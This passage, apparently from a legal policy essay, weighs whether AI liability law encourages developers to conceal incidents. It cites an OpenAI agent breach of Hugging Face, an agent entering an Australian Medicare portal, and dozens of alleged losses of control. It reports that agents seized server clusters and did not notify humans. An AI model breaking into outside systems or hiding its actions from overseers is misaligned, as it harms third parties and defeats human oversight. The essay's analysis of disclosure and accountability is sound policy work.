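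The best direct evidence for the concealment argument comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with security breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation after a breach to keep its findings confidential. Some lawyers tell investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, and restrict who inside the company can see the findings. The interviews don't show how many later breaches these practices caused, but professionals like those interviewed are the most likely to advise an AI developer whose agent has broken into someone's computer.

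Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals. Regulators can make carmakers and chemical companies test their products and report what they find, while developers of frontier AI face much weaker duties. The public also depends on developers to discover risks, because a few companies have most of the expertise. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois help, but they leave developers a lot of freedom to decide what to test.

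Strict liability would not remove the incentive for secrecy. A developer would have less reason to hide its carelessness, since a victim could win without proving it, though evidence of carelessness could still increase punitive damages. But the developer would have more reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm. Under negligence, evidence that a developer took care can help its defence. In its defence against the Raines, for example, OpenAI pointed to safety test results it had published for GPT-4o.

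Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that detailed safety records reduce liability for responsible developers, because companies can use the records to show a court that they took care. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that nuclear operators with well-documented safety management could face less liability and get insurance more easily. They also argue that requiring aviation software makers to document each stage of development has helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

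Kierans and colleagues' argument holds for a company whose records are mostly good, and the opinions they cite come from an industry where regulators inspect the plants. An AI developer can't know before testing whether its records will be good. If it fears a bad result, it may do better in court with a vague policy and few measurements. Kierans and colleagues themselves describe how Japan's nuclear industry avoided "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster while formally complying with the rules.

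Liability might also make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that has caused more harm than it can pay for but has not yet lost in court. It may race to release a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since a second disaster would add little to what it already stands to lose.

### OpenAI's reports and California's subpoenas

The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach supports both sides. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026, the same day METR published its own, before anyone had sued over the breach. LASST filed its complaint less than five weeks later and, according to Bot Mutiny, took much of its account from the two reports. The complaint quoted OpenAI's finding that the agents went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of servers in "under 13 hours", and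 METR's finding that agents "did not attempt to notify humans".

Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own servers but not the alerts and written reasoning inside OpenAI. Without the reports, LASST would have had a much weaker argument that OpenAI knew what was happening. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

Yet OpenAI published the report even though it must have expected lawsuits. It may have wanted to reassure customers or governments, or to help other developers avoid the same mistake. It also had little chance of keeping the breach secret, because Hugging Face knew about it and published its own account. A better test is what a developer does when the victim hasn't noticed. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia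 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay could mean that OpenAI concealed the breach, or that it took months to discover it, which would also be a bad sign.

California says OpenAI became less forthcoming once the state started asking questions. Attorney General Bonta revealed on October 1 that he had subpoenaed the company (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*), and he sued it in November. He alleges that OpenAI admitted the 80 or more losses of control to his office but refused to detail "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Florida made a similar accusation in its June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT, claiming that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

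If Bonta is right, OpenAI gave the public a detailed account of one famous incident and gave the state very little about dozens of others. That would fit the concealment argument, but no court has tested the allegation, and companies often resist broad subpoenas, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting security details. Because the dispute concerns a regulator's investigation, it doesn't show that private lawsuits caused the secrecy, though it does show that replacing lawsuits with regulators would not automatically make companies more open.

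### Letting companies fix and report problems

The law already tries to keep lawsuits from discouraging repairs. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a victim from using a company's repairs after an injury as evidence of negligence or a defect. For example, if a developer cuts its test network off from the internet after a breach, the victim can't cite that as proof that the old network was unsafe. The victim can still mention the repair for other purposes, such as rebutting the developer's claim that cutting the network off was impossible.

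California's version of the rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to strict product liability claims. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unrepaired just to keep one victim from using the repair as evidence. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safety changes to prove a design defect, but not negligence.

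The rule also protects the repair more than the investigation behind it. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer's analysis of an accident was not itself a repair, so the jury could hear it. A technical report like OpenAI's would probably get no protection either. If the main worry is that developers will stop investigating, the rule does little to address it.

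Aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, although the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its view of the cause. Federal law bars victims from using the Board's report in a suit for damages, but they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators collected.

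The same division could work for AI. A developer would send a public agency its explanation of an incident, and victims could not use that explanation in court. They could still get the agent's logs, the alerts and staff messages from the time of the incident. The protection must cover only documents written for the agency, because otherwise a developer could keep any embarrassing email out of court by attaching it to a report.

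Hospitals provide some evidence that openness need not lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its mistakes and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Allen Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Unlike the hospital, which knew who its patients were and could apologise to them, an AI developer may not know whom its agents have harmed.

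California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and exempts the reports from public-records requests. But the definition of such an incident largely depends on death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not count. The reporting requirement would be more useful if it covered any unauthorised entry into an outside computer, and any escape from a test that nearly caused one.

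Some incidents may be known only to a few employees. In a letter about the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation if they report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also asked the company to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, though a letter can't force a company to do either.

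### Making silence expensive

Protected reporting makes it less risky for companies to disclose incidents but doesn't force them to. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer loses a lawsuit over an incident that it failed to disclose. Suppose an incident costs outsiders $10 million. A developer that discloses it will pay $10 million, while one that hides it has a 20% chance of being caught and so would pay $2 million on average. Courts would have to award more than $50 million in concealed cases to make disclosure cheaper.

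If the chance of detection is 20%, the punitive damages needed for deterrence are about four times the harm, which is probably within constitutional limits. If the chance is 5%, they are about nineteen times the harm, and an appeals court might well reduce them. Punitive damages are therefore least likely to deter concealment when it is hardest to detect.

Punishing developers only for hiding what they knew would also give them more reason to avoid finding out. Ramakrishnan instead suggests imposing the extra damages on developers that did not take reasonable measures to discover the incident. He also suggests extra damages against developers that don't hire independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. These rules would make it expensive for developers not to know about incidents, but only after a victim had found out about the harm and won a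 lawsuit.

Requiring companies to keep records is a more direct answer. Kierans and colleagues want companies to document which risks they accepted and why. Logs of what AI agents do are at least as important, because they are harder to write with a future jury in mind. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. These monitors can record every warning, but a developer worried about lawsuits might keep the records only briefly. If electronic records are lost, a federal judge can generally tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. That rule doesn't cover records a company never made, so the law would have to require companies to make them.

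Requiring companies to disclose risks without requiring them to test for risks could backfire. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell model this in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, firms under negligence do less research when they must disclose whatever they learn than when they can stay quiet about bad news. Under strict liability the difference disappears, because firms pay for the harm either way. The model leaves out victims who can't prove what injured them, the problem that worries Ramakrishnan.

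He therefore concludes that governments should require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is harmed, and empower officials or independent experts to check. In 2024, he argued in *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging. He would keep liability alongside regulation.

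The argument is a convincing case for required testing, but a much less convincing one for weakening liability. A developer that victims could not sue would still want to hide bad results from customers and investors, and would have less reason to fix the problems it found.

Regulation also needs a serious penalty for lying to the regulator. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits, saying that Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Cruise later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over its incomplete reports. Losing the right to operate in California was a much more serious penalty than these fines, which were small for a company owned by General Motors. An AI regulator that could stop a developer's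 tests would have similar power.

### Which data would decide it

If companies report fewer incidents, they may have become safer or better at hiding them. Comparing their reports with incidents that outsiders discover for themselves, as Hugging Face did, would show which.

| | Incidents outsiders discovered | Of those, how many the developers had already reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new liability law | 40 | 30 |
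| Afterwards, if developers became more careful | 20 | 15 |
| Afterwards, if developers became more secretive | 40 | 10 |

Researchers would have to adjust for how much work the agents did, since agents that did more tasks would cause more incidents at the same level of safety. They would also need outsiders to keep looking for incidents equally hard. An agency could help by paying security firms to check a random sample of company networks each year for intrusions by AI agents.

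Comparing states would work better for deployers than for developers, because a developer sells the same model everywhere. If one state made hospitals strictly liable for their AI agents and a neighbouring state did not, researchers could compare how often agents deleted or exposed records, much as Zabinski and Black did with malpractice caps. They could also check whether hospitals in the stricter state kept fewer logs.

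Testing whether lawsuits discourage research would require access to companies' internal records. An auditor could count how many risky behaviours staff noticed, how many of these the company studied further, and how many of those studies it wrote up, and could record when its lawyers became involved. If write-ups fell after each major lawsuit while staff noticed as many problems as before, that would be strong evidence for Ramakrishnan's argument. If companies fixed problems after each lawsuit, that would be evidence of deterrence, especially if competitors that had the same problem and the same bad press but were not sued left it unfixed.
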